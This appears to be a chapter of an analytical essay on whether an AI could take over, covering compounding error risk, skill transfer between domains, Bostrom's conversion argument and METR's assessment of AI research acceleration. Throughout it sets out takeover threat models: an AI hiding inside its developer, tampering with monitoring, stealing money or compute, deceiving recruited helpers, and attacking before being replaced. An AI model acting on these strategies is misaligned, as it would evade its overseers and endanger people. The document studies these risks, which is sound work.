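An AI can correct an error only if it survives it. The AI that ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a café could have returned them or gone on selling coffee. But if an AI offered an army officer a bribe and the officer reported it, the AI could not undo the disclosure. Other errors do lasting damage even if nobody learns who made them. For example, an AI's attack might destroy the only factory able to make a part it needs.

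A few steps of this kind can matter more than all the others together. Suppose a campaign has 1,000 steps. On 950 of them the AI can repair almost any mistake, so the chance of lasting failure is one in 10,000 per step. On the other 50, it has a 1 per cent chance of making a fatal error. Its overall chance of success is

0.9999<sup>950</sup> × 0.99<sup>50</sup>,

or about 55 per cent. The 950 ordinary steps alone would leave it with a 91 per cent chance. If the risk on each of the 50 dangerous steps is 5 per cent, its overall chance drops to 7 per cent.

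The German officers who tried to kill Hitler on 20 July 1944 had prepared detailed orders for taking control of the state afterwards. Claus von Stauffenberg carried two bombs but was interrupted and armed only one. Hitler survived the blast, which left the rest of the preparation of little use. The plotters in Berlin then waited for hours before issuing most of their orders, and a firing squad shot Stauffenberg that night.

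An AI could reduce such risks by checking its decisions before acting on them. For example, copies of the AI could search a message for anything suspicious before it went out. This would catch slips more readily than bad judgments. A reviewing copy can easily spot a wrong name, but if it shares the writer's mistaken view of the recipient, it will approve a message that leads the recipient to call the police.

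The AI could also choose a plan with fewer dangerous steps. In Cotra's scenario, agents hide inside the company that built them, and the company gradually gives them more work. They spend most of their time doing their ordinary jobs. Many of their mistakes would look like ordinary bugs, and employees would help fix them. The agents would risk exposure mainly when they tampered with monitoring or tried to recruit a new model.

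### Does unreliability rule out a takeover?

Agents still fail at about half of real research tasks that take a few hours, so it is reasonable to doubt that present systems could run a campaign for years. This failure rate is much weaker evidence that no AI could ever succeed, because people also make many mistakes and sometimes seize power anyway.

Conspirators can even recover from mistakes that expose them. In Sarajevo in June 1914, a plotter threw a bomb at Archduke Franz Ferdinand, but it missed and exploded under the next car. The archduke carried on with his visit. Later that morning his driver, whom nobody had told about a change of route, took a wrong turn and stopped near Gavrilo Princip, another plotter, who shot the archduke. The Bolsheviks likewise recovered from the failed rising of July 1917, because the government never destroyed the party. Successful plots leave better records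 than abandoned ones, so these cases show only that an error need not be fatal.

Whether an error is fatal depends partly on the defenders. Suppose an AI must take 50 dangerous steps, with a 5 per cent chance of making a revealing mistake at each one. If the defenders notice and act on every mistake, the AI has an 8 per cent chance of getting through. If they notice and act on only one in ten, its chance is 78 per cent. For weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff missed or misunderstood signs of what its agents were doing.

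An AI could not count on its old mistakes staying hidden. Computers keep records, so those mistakes would leave much more evidence than a human conspirator's careless remark in a café. An investigator may recognize a clue months after it seemed meaningless, and once defenders understand one incident, they can search years of records for others like it.

The risk to defenders also compounds if there are many attempts. If each of 50 independent attempts had a 2 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 64 per cent. Real attempts would probably not be independent, since a failed one would alert governments and prompt developers to fix whatever had gone wrong. But a world with many powerful AIs could be in danger even if each was quite unlikely to win.

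An AI that knew its own failure rate might also wait for better odds. In the model of rational aggression that Sotala describes, an AI with a good life under human control would need a fairly high chance of success before it attacked. But waiting is risky because developers retrain and replace their models, and a newer model may have different goals. An AI that expected to be replaced within a few months might attack despite poor odds. An AI might also misjudge its own reliability and attempt a takeover that it had almost no chance of completing.

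Having several routes to the same goal would help an AI if it could survive failing on some of them. Three independent routes with a 37 per cent chance each would give it a 75 per cent chance that at least one worked. It could raise money this way or keep spare copies of itself on different computers. The routes would not be independent if a failure on one exposed the others. If each had a 20 per cent chance of revealing the whole plan, using all three would raise the risk of discovery to 49 per cent.

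Redundancy would be least useful for the judgments that current models make poorly, such as how a rival will respond to a threat. In 8 per cent of the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam, models had solved a well-known version of a puzzle and overlooked the detail that made this one different, or had accepted a false premise. An AI deciding whether a general would join a coup might make the same kind of mistake by treating the situation like a famous coup and overlooking an important difference. It could ask 1,000 copies of itself and get the same answer from all, and it would learn whether that answer was right only after approaching the general.

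## Does training in one domain make a neural network better at others?

*Transfer* is improvement in one domain that results from training in another. Through transfer, an AI that misjudges generals might get better at judging them without practising on them. If training in mathematics or programming also made an AI a better judge of people, developers who only wanted it to program well could also make it good at conspiring.

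Strong language models tend to be good at most things, but this may be because they learned each skill directly, rather than because skills transferred between domains. Developers train the largest models on nearly everything, much as a school whose pupils do well in both French and physics may simply teach both subjects well.

### A general factor in test scores

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, and proposed that a single general ability explained the pattern. Researchers now apply similar methods to AI models' benchmark scores.

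Researchers use factor analysis and a related method, principal component analysis, to look for a few underlying scores that account for most of the differences in a large table of results. Suppose many models take ten benchmarks. If the models that do well on one benchmark do well on all of them, a single number for each model, roughly its average, will predict most of its ten scores. No single number will predict much if scores on different benchmarks are unrelated.

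The best such number is the first component. If every pair among *k* benchmarks has the same correlation *r*, the first component accounts for

[1 + (*k* − 1)*r*] / *k*

of the variance, which measures how much the scores differ. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between models' rankings on pairs of 17 benchmarks. If every pair had exactly that correlation, one number would account for about 75 per cent of the variance.

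Most published figures are about this size. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found that the first component accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the variation among 77 models, and the first three for about 97 per cent. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75 per cent across 156 models and ten benchmarks.

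These numbers don't show that improving one ability improves the rest. Ruan and colleagues found that within each family of models, the first component rose steadily with the logarithm of the computing power used in training, so bigger training runs may have raised all the scores separately. A model's age has a similar effect. A 2025 model will outscore one from 2019 on almost any benchmark, so even unrelated skills will be highly correlated across models from those years.

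The result also depends on the choice of tests. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that a general factor explained 90 per cent of the variance in a core of five benchmarks. But scores on HumanEval, a programming test, and MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, were almost uncorrelated. Written tests alone also can't show whether a model that is good at algebra is good at running a coalition.

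In late 2025, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analysed a wider set of 39 benchmarks. The first component accounted for only about half the variance. A much smaller second component, barely distinguishable from noise, identified models that were good at working as agents but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The highest scorers on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

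Epoch describes two worlds that would produce such results. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are independent, and models get better at all of them because developers work on all of them. Epoch treats the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents and this had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

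### Training on mathematics alone

Researchers test for transfer directly by training a model in one domain and comparing its scores in other domains before and after. They mostly use either reinforcement learning, in which the model finds its own solutions, or supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitates worked solutions, often from a stronger model.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tried both on the Chinese model Qwen3-14B, using about 47,000 mathematics problems and nothing else. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

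| Test | Before | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| Questions about a text (CoQA) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |

Both versions became far better at mathematics, but only reinforcement learning improved the model in every area. Huan and colleagues think this is because reinforcement learning changed the model less. When they asked the model for a resignation email, reinforcement learning had changed which word it preferred at only 14 points in the text. Supervised fine-tuning had done so at 158, and many of the new words, such as "wait" and "alternatively", belonged in a mathematical argument.

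Some of the apparent transfer may come from how the researchers ran the tests. On ACPBench, a planning test, Huan and colleagues recorded a jump from 10.7 to 65.4 per cent after reinforcement learning on mathematics data. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, scored the same starting model at 54.3 per cent, and their own training run on the same data raised it to 66.1. The model did improve in both cases, but 12 points is a much better estimate of the gain than 55.

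Supervised fine-tuning can also improve performance in other domains if it goes on for long enough. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) reproduced the poor results by training Qwen3-14B on about 20,000 mathematical solutions once. When they trained it on the same solutions eight times, several scores outside mathematics fell at first, then rose well above their starting point. Programming rose from 37.5 to 55.1 per cent and graduate-level science from 44.1 to 63.3 per cent.

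Ren and colleagues then replaced the mathematics training with Countdown, a game in which the player combines a few numbers to reach a target. The model's science score still rose to 53 per cent. Countdown teaches no science, so the model had probably learned habits useful in both, such as checking its work and trying another approach when one fails.

After training on long mathematical solutions, models also became more likely to comply with harmful requests. Excuses such as "for educational purposes" appeared in 67 per cent of their responses, up from 6 per cent before. Ren and colleagues suggest that one of the habits the models had learned, persisting through obstacles, led them to treat their own rules against helping as another obstacle.

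### Some domains gain much more than others

Mathematics is an unusually easy subject to improve by accident. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 5,000 problems from one of four domains at a time. The table shows how many percentage points it gained on each test:

| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
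|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Training on logic problems improved the model's mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did. This is probably because the model had already learned the mathematics from its general training text, and any practice at careful reasoning helped it apply what it had learned. The logic problems are unlikely to have taught it that much algebra. The general text probably contained far fewer logic problems like those in the test, so the model had little to draw on until it practised them.

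Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) found much the same in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, using two larger models and six domains. The models got better at mathematics, programming and science when they trained on other subjects. They improved little at logic, predicting what a program will do, and answering questions about tables unless they trained on those tasks directly.

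A model trained on all six domains scored 39 per cent on zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out who lives in which house from a list of clues. Three models built on the same base but trained mainly on mathematics or science scored 1 per cent or less.

Training in one domain can also make a model worse at another. Yang and colleagues' model scored 38 per cent in science after science training, but only 25 per cent once they had trained it on mathematics as well. In the experiments by Cheng, Hao and colleagues, training on harder mathematics problems raised a competition score by 6 points but lowered a basic programming score by 9. Training on a mix of all the domains mostly avoided such losses. A developer who does this gets a broadly able model, but much of that breadth comes from training it on many domains.

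### Why the same training can help one model and hurt another

Cheng, Huang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma 3 on the same mathematics problems. The models are similar in size, with 14 billion and 12 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) respectively. Qwen improved at science, planning and competitive programming, while Gemma got slightly worse at all three. On a test of using software tools, Qwen's score fell by 8 points and Gemma's rose by 9. But Gemma gained only about 2 points in mathematics, so there was little improvement that could carry over to other domains.

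They explain such differences by treating each answer as a choice of strategy followed by an attempt to carry it out. Training in one domain makes some strategies more common, and the model then uses them elsewhere. Let *F* be the strategies that training favours, *W* the strategies that work on a new task, and *P* how often the model used each before training. In the extreme case, where the model abandons every other strategy and always carries out its choice correctly, its chance of success on the new task becomes

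*P*(*F* and *W*) / *P*(*F*).

Suppose a model facing a new kind of problem uses strategy A 20 per cent of the time, B 20 per cent and C 60 per cent. Training in another domain then leads it to use A and B half the time each and never C. Its success rate on the new problem rises from 20 to 50 per cent if only A works, but falls from 60 per cent to zero if only C works.

Real training reduces the variety of a model's strategies less drastically. On 240 questions, Qwen used an average of 3.2 strategies per question before the mathematical training and 2.7 afterwards. About one in eight of the trained model's answers used a strategy that had not appeared in any of the original model's 16 attempts at the question, so training may sometimes add strategies too.

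On this account, whether mathematical training would help an AI take over the world depends on whether the strategies that solve equations also work on people. Breaking a problem into parts probably would, but a habit of looking for the one correct answer could hurt the AI in a negotiation.

### Agents that learn one environment

A takeover would require long series of actions, and the evidence that training transfers between tasks of that kind is weaker. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained each agent in one of five environments: a shopping website, a search engine, a household, a crafting game and a simple grid world. Training on the shopping site raised the larger of their two models from 29 to 87 per cent there, but by an average of only 5 points in the other four environments. Across both models and all five training environments, the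 average change in the other environments ranged from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 7. Training in the grid world cut the larger model's shopping score from 29 to 10 per cent.

Skills carried over much better within an environment. Practice on easy shopping tasks raised the same model's score on hard ones by 60 points. Similarly, an agent that learned to break into one company's network might do well on harder targets of the same kind but improve little at running a factory.

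Developers may be able to improve on this. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that agents transferred better to other environments when their training environments gave them more information and required more complex planning. Even adding irrelevant details to what an agent saw during training made it more robust in other environments, presumably because it had to learn what to ignore.

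The largest model in these experiments had 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the best commercial models have. In Ren and colleagues' tests, transfer grew with the model's ability. The same data that helped a 14-billion-parameter model gave a 1.7-billion-parameter model little improvement or made it worse. Transfer in the strongest models of late 2026 could therefore be considerably greater. But Cheng, Hao and colleagues saw nearly the same pattern of strong and weak domains at 7 billion parameters as at 32 billion.

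### Superhuman at one thing

Game programs are the clearest examples of great skill that does not transfer to other domains. AlphaZero taught itself Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, and beat the strongest existing program in each. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, using the same learning method and starting from scratch each time. The chess network could only take in chess positions and produce chess moves, so nobody could use it to play Go or to do anything outside games.

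AlphaZero shows that superhuman ability in one domain need not bring ability in others. It is weaker evidence about language models, which begin with broad knowledge and can attempt any task that someone can put into words. But language models can be narrow too. *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026) describes models that learned to write coherent solutions to competition problems without any earlier training on ordinary language. Those that learned mathematics failed at programming, and vice versa.

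A narrow system could be dangerous without looking impressive overall. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model may score low on its general index despite being very capable in its field.

### Which takeover abilities would improve together?

None of these experiments measured whether training in mathematics or code helps a model persuade real people, judge a political situation or do physical work. This section's conclusions about those abilities are inferred from how models learn.

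Coding, mathematics and hacking probably improve together. Computers can check the results, so developers can train all three with reinforcement learning on a huge scale. They also share strategies, such as testing a guess and tracing an error to its source. But the benefits can be lopsided. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) trained small models to pick the best of several solutions. Training on mathematics helped them choose between programs, but training on programs hardly helped with mathematics, perhaps because a faulty program can pass an incomplete set of tests.

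Claude Mythos Preview may be the most important example of transfer to hacking, but sources disagree about whether its skill came from transfer. AISI says the best models two years earlier could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks, and its skill came from training in coding, reasoning and acting autonomously. The blog post *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) suggests that Anthropic instead used reinforcement learning on hacking itself.

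Anthropic knows how it trained the model, while the blogger is guessing. But nobody has published an experiment comparing versions of the model trained with and without security tasks, which would settle how far the skill transferred. Coding and hacking also overlap. A programmer who is good at finding bugs already has much of what a hacker needs, so even clear transfer from coding to hacking would be weak evidence that training in coding also improves diplomacy.

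Persuasion is slower to practise. In the experiments by Cheng, Huang and colleagues, each model wrote about 1.6 million answers in 200 rounds of training. If every answer had been a ten-minute conversation with a person, they would have taken about 270,000 hours, or more than 130 years of full-time work. A company with millions of users could collect that many conversations, but users would seldom reveal whether they had changed their minds. An AI preparing a coup could also hardly practise on the public.

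Developers can partly work around poor feedback, as Hackenburg and colleagues did when they had a second model choose the most persuasive replies. *Golden Goose* (2026) notes that developers using this kind of training usually discard tasks whose answers a computer cannot easily check. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) turned open-ended tasks into multiple-choice questions, with a modest gain of about 3 points over a standard method that relies on human preferences. This approach requires someone to know which choice is better. The answer to a question such as whether a minister will resign may arrive months later and still not show whether the prediction was well reasoned or lucky.

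Training on text probably helps least with physical work. A robot can't learn how hard its own fingers are squeezing an egg by reading about how to pick one up. Better general reasoning might help the robot plan a repair, but it would still need to practice controlling its own body, either in a simulator or in a workshop, where mistakes can break things.

METR's finding that agents were much better at software than at strategic judgment fits this picture, but it also fits a more hopeful reading, in which judgment is improving too but started further behind. In later tests, METR found that agents had improved at designing evaluations, a task that is hard to score automatically. Outsiders can't tell whether that progress came from better programming or from direct practice, because the companies do not publish a full account of what they trained their models to do.

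## Could one superhuman ability be used to acquire the rest?

*Conversion* is the deliberate use of one ability to acquire another, such as earning money to pay for research. An AI whose training left it poor at judging people might use conversion to fix that weakness. Bostrom's claim that intelligence amplification alone could be enough for a takeover depends on conversion, because an AI could be brilliant at improving AI but lack his other five superpowers.

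### Bostrom's argument

The argument needs four premises:

- Improving AI is an intellectual skill, so a machine could become much better at it than people are.
- Such a machine could build any mental skill it lacked, either into itself or into a successor.
- It could finish before anyone stopped it or built something equally capable.
- The improved system would still pursue the original AI's goals.

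Bostrom distinguishes between a system's direct reach, which is what it can do now, and its indirect reach, which is what it could do by first building something better. He writes that with enough skill at intelligence amplification, "all other intellectual abilities are within a system's indirect reach". *Superintelligence 5*, a summary of an earlier chapter of his book, applies this idea to different kinds of superintelligence. A very fast mind and a huge collection of ordinary minds would be good at different tasks, but each could eventually create the other, so their indirect reach is the same.

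Indirect reach includes any ability a system could eventually acquire, however long that takes. If people can eventually build a superintelligence, everything it could do is already within humanity's indirect reach. So the argument depends heavily on how quickly the AI could build its missing skills. A discussion question in *Superintelligence 8* supposes that each new superpower takes about a year. An AI that started with one of the six and built the others in turn would need about five years, and for much of that time it would have to hide from its developers without superhuman strategy or persuasion.

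It might even delay learning those skills. A commenter there points out that an AI that had to relearn everything after each redesign would do best to learn only what it needed for research until its design settled. It would then be worst at handling people when its developers could most easily shut it down.

The AI would also have to trust its successor to share its goals. AI developers cannot yet guarantee what goals a new model will have, and an AI might have the same difficulty even if it were very good at making models more capable. If it got the goals wrong, the successor could work against it.

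### Other starting points

An AI that was not a great researcher might get humans to do the research. Another commenter on *Superintelligence 8* suggests that an AI with superhuman persuasion could win over human AI researchers. An AI could instead make money through hacking or economic productivity, or through technology research if it had some basic ability to navigate the economy. It might then need only ordinary human persuasiveness to hire researchers. The commenter thinks human-level strategy would be enough for all of this.

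The ability to navigate the economy is easy to underrate. Charles Goodyear, who invented vulcanised rubber, died in 1860 owing about $200,000.

North Korea is probably the best real example of a chain of conversions. Its hackers steal cryptocurrency, and United Nations investigators believe the proceeds help pay for its nuclear and missile programmes. But the hackers work for a state that already had scientists, laboratories and territory.

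An AI that made its money by trading would meet resistance as it grew. One reader in the 2014 discussion predicted that the world would close its stock markets rather than let a single trader dominate them. The New York exchange took a milder step in 1980, when it restricted further purchases of silver after the Hunt brothers of Texas had bought a large share of the world's supply. The price collapsed, and the brothers lost more than $1 billion. Another reader thought an AI might earn billions by trading but would have to buy and run companies to get much further.

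Money can buy AI research fairly quickly, but not without attracting attention. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and by mid-2025 it had raised more than $10 billion and built one of the strongest models in the world. By then, residents of Memphis were campaigning against the gas turbines at its main data centre.

Persuading researchers would take fewer resources, but each recruit could expose the AI. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine became convinced that the company's LaMDA model was sentient, and put it in touch with a lawyer. Google put him on leave and then dismissed him. An AI that wanted its recruits to improve it would also have to pick people with the right skills and access, and judge whether their work was good.

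Nobody has measured how long an AI would need for any of these conversions, so the times in the table are guesses based on comparable human projects.

| Conversion | What goes in | Rough time | Who might notice | What the AI must already have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research into a missing skill | Computing power, data, a way to score the skill | Months for each new model | The developer | Good research judgment |
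| Hacking into money | A flaw in a bank or exchange | Days to steal, months to launder | Victims, police, exchanges | Skill at concealment |
| Hacking into computing power | A flaw in a data centre's systems | Hours or days | The owner of the machines | A way to keep its access |
| Business or trading into money | Starting capital, customers | Years | Banks, tax authorities, rivals | Reliability over long periods |
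| Technology research into money | Experiments, a factory or a buyer | Years | Customers, competitors | Some business sense |
| Money into AI research | Billions of dollars, chips, staff | About two years | Suppliers, employees, neighbours | Ordinary persuasion, skill at management |
| Persuasion into researchers' help | Long conversations, something to offer | Months | Recruits and their colleagues | Enough technical knowledge to direct them |

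An AI could use money, stolen computers or recruits to get AI research done. These would give it a missing mental skill only if the research could produce that skill, so doubts about Bostrom's second premise apply to these routes too.

### What AI research might not supply

Some skills depend on information that an AI can get only from the outside world. As one commenter on *Superintelligence 8* notes, books leave out much sensitive military and government knowledge, and people share it only with those they have come to trust. So an AI that redesigned itself overnight might still not know which ministers dislike each other. Trial and error also takes time, perhaps enough for a competing AI project to take off.

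An AI with superhuman skill at AI research might find ways to learn more from less data. A thirteen-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, while developers train large language models on trillions, so there is probably a lot of room for improvement. An AI with many users could also gather experience in thousands of offices at once. These arguments are fairly convincing for general skill with people, but less so for skill at dealing with a particular government's cabinet, because the relevant evidence may be private.

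Computing power is another possible limit, since researchers have to test their ideas. Suppose *R* is the rate at which they find improvements, *L* is the amount of research labour and *C* is the computing power available for experiments. A simple model treats the two inputs as equally important:

*R* = *L*<sup>½</sup> × *C*<sup>½</sup>.

A hundredfold increase in labour alone would make progress ten times as fast. The speedup would be much more limited if extra labour could not make up for missing experiments at all. O’Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, argues that a team that writes code several times faster still has to wait for computer time, electricity and clean data.

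A similar limit can apply within a researcher's day. If people spend half their time coding and every project needs a fixed amount of other work, even instant coding can at most double their output. This example comes from a participant in a discussion of a post by Kwa, who led METR's original study of time horizons.

An AI might get around some of this by choosing more informative experiments or making its software more efficient. Sotala's *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* describes a "hardware overhang", in which chips have improved faster than the software that runs on them. A new algorithm could then suddenly let thousands or millions of AIs run on existing machines. Designing faster chips would take longer while the AI still needed people to make them.

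Computing power would be a particular problem for an AI that had escaped. Suppose it controlled a hundredth as much computing power as its developer. Its researchers would be copies of itself running on that computing power, so it would have a hundredth of the labour and experiments, and by the formula it would make progress a hundredth as fast. It would soon fall behind unless it kept stealing the developer's discoveries, so an AI that meant to improve itself would have good reason to stay inside the company.

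The economist Robin Hanson developed a deeper objection in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. He thinks "intelligence" is a name for a large collection of separate mental tools, and that most progress comes from many small advances rather than one general insight. In a 2011 blog post he mocked the alternative by imagining a "grand unified theory of betterness", whose discoverer would use it to become better at everything, including at becoming better. If Hanson is right, an AI would have to build its missing skills piece by piece, while the rest of the world was also finding useful pieces.

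Yudkowsky replied that a few changes to a brain can matter a great deal, since human brains are built much like chimpanzee brains. The history of AI since then partly supports both sides. One network design, the transformer, has worked for translation, programming, mathematics and images, the sort of general advance Hanson thought rare. But developers also needed enormous amounts of human writing and years of separate improvements to make it work well.

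Even if Hanson is right that progress comes from many small improvements, a million copies of an AI could look for a million of them at once. His objection is then mainly a reason to doubt that one AI would get far ahead, because rival developers could do the same with copies of their own AIs.

### Anthropic's acceleration in 2026

The best evidence on whether AI can speed up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

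This figure is very uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. On a score that combines many benchmarks, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable analyses gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR thought Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or other companies might tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

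METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives some of the interview evidence. One researcher said that testing an idea used to take a day or two of preparation, so people skipped some experiments, and that AI now let them try many more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

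Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than twice as much research labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, separates progress into larger training runs and better methods. If each had contributed half, and training runs kept growing at the old rate, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. By the formula for *R*, this would take nine times as much labour with no extra computing power for experiments.

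Cotra's own range is four to nine times, but she raises it to about ten because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said their best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR considered this very loose evidence.

Cotra warns that the acceleration could compound, since better AI would speed up the research that produces still better AI. A naive extrapolation, she says, implies superintelligence within a year. But by her own reasoning, each new improvement also takes more work to find than the last, so AI's contribution has to keep growing just to maintain the present pace.

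*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This counts against O'Shei's view that computing power will soon be decisive. But outsiders cannot check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

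Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company meets it by observing or expecting two years' worth of normal progress in one year, if automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the gain. On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, basing this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

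METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the company's private figures, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not yet crossed it. A model would also meet the policy's threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, but the company did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was close to that.

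### Do the gains reach beyond well-specified tasks?

Bostrom's argument works only if AI research can produce skills such as strategy and persuasion, but METR measured progress mainly on tasks with clear goals and gradable answers. METR is uncertain how progress on these tasks relates to broader capability. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, but had only about a year of earlier results for comparison.

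METR's later tests are consistent with this, as models were still weak at judgment. This weakness could limit AI research itself. Newsroom America cites choosing a new research direction as an example of work that is hard to train for. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though Anthropic's researchers described early signs that it might soon.

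An AI could therefore become superhuman at writing and running experiments while still depending on people to decide which ones matter. That would already make its developer much faster. But it would not let the AI carry out Bostrom's plan in secret, because the people choosing the experiments would have to cooperate.

### Which conversions have good support?

Businesses routinely turn money into AI research. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026, which gave them more to spend on computing power. Hacking can also produce money, as it did in the Bybit theft. But the known examples of both involve organisations with human staff, and an AI would have to manage without staff or find a way to hire some.

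AI can also help turn research into better programming and mathematics. The assessment of Anthropic supports this, even at the lower end of METR's estimates. It does not show that an AI could do this alone, since Anthropic supplied the computers and its researchers directed much of the work.

Research can also improve persuasion. Training made Hackenburg and colleagues' models more persuasive, but people designed the method, and tens of thousands of paid participants supplied the data. No published experiment shows an AI finding and fixing a weakness in its own judgment of people. It is therefore still an assumption that superhuman AI research would be enough to produce superhuman strategy, and that an AI could persuade researchers to improve it without anyone finding out.

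Developers may give the AI some of the abilities it lacks. Companies want models that can negotiate, manage projects and give good advice, and they can collect data on these skills openly from millions of customers. An AI without these skills might do better to wait for its next upgrade than to steal money and build a laboratory, provided it expected its goals to survive the retraining.

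## Can an AI fill its gaps with tools, people and other AIs?

An AI can manage without a skill if someone who has it will use it on the AI's behalf. Lenin never had to learn to command a division because the Bolsheviks conscripted the tsar's former officers into the Red Army. Similarly, an AI that judged people badly or had no hands might find others to judge people or do physical work for it.

Outside help can fill a gap only under certain conditions:

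- The AI must know that it has the gap.
- It must be able to describe the missing work well enough for a helper to do it.
- It must be able to tell a good result from a bad one.
- It must be able to pay, persuade or force the helper.
- It must hide its purpose from any helper who would object.

An AI planning a takeover would usually have to worry about secrecy, unlike the Bolsheviks, whose purpose for the Red Army was public knowledge.

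AI systems can be bad at noticing their own gaps. In 2025 the AI Village, a project that gives AI models their own computers and open-ended goals, had several models compete to sell merchandise online. The policy researcher Helen Toner recounts in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* that Google's Gemini wrote a blog post complaining of technical faults, including a publish button that did not respond. All but one of these faults came from Gemini failing to click in the right place. A model that thinks the website is broken will report a bug instead of looking for someone who can click for it.

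Describing the work can be just as hard. Toner has a colleague who manages grants at Georgetown University, where some of the guidance is out of date and the job depends on knowing who to call. An AI could not hand that job to a stranger with a page of instructions, so it would have to recruit someone who already had the contacts.

Different helpers raise different problems:

| Helper | What it adds | Can the AI judge the result? | What it costs | How it could expose the AI |
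|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software tools | Calculation, memory, exact checks | Usually | Little | Records of their use |
| Copies of the AI | Labour, a second look | No better than the AI can judge its own work | Computing power | Messages between copies |
| Other AIs | Different skills | Often not, if the AI lacks the skill itself | Access, money or a shared aim | Their developers may be watching |
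| Hired people | Hands, local knowledge, legal standing | Depends on the job | Money | They may talk |
| Willing allies | Authority, contacts, judgment | Often only after the event | A share of the power | They may change sides |

### Copies and tools

The most impressive AI teams so far have worked on mathematics. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents spent 11 days translating the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The result was 13 million lines long. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people sometimes commented on priorities, but the only mathematics they wrote was a one-line statement of the theorem.

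Earlier attempts to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem failed because the AI agents lost track of the project and stopped working together. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* credits the later success to Prove2Me, a platform that kept a map of which statements depended on which others. The platform filled the gap in the agents' abilities, but human researchers had designed it, and Anthropic's staff decided to use it.

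The copies also checked one another's work. Before an agent tried to prove a statement, others usually checked whether it was true, and they caught several false ones early. On the third day, one agent abandoned its planned proof after another pointed out a mistake.

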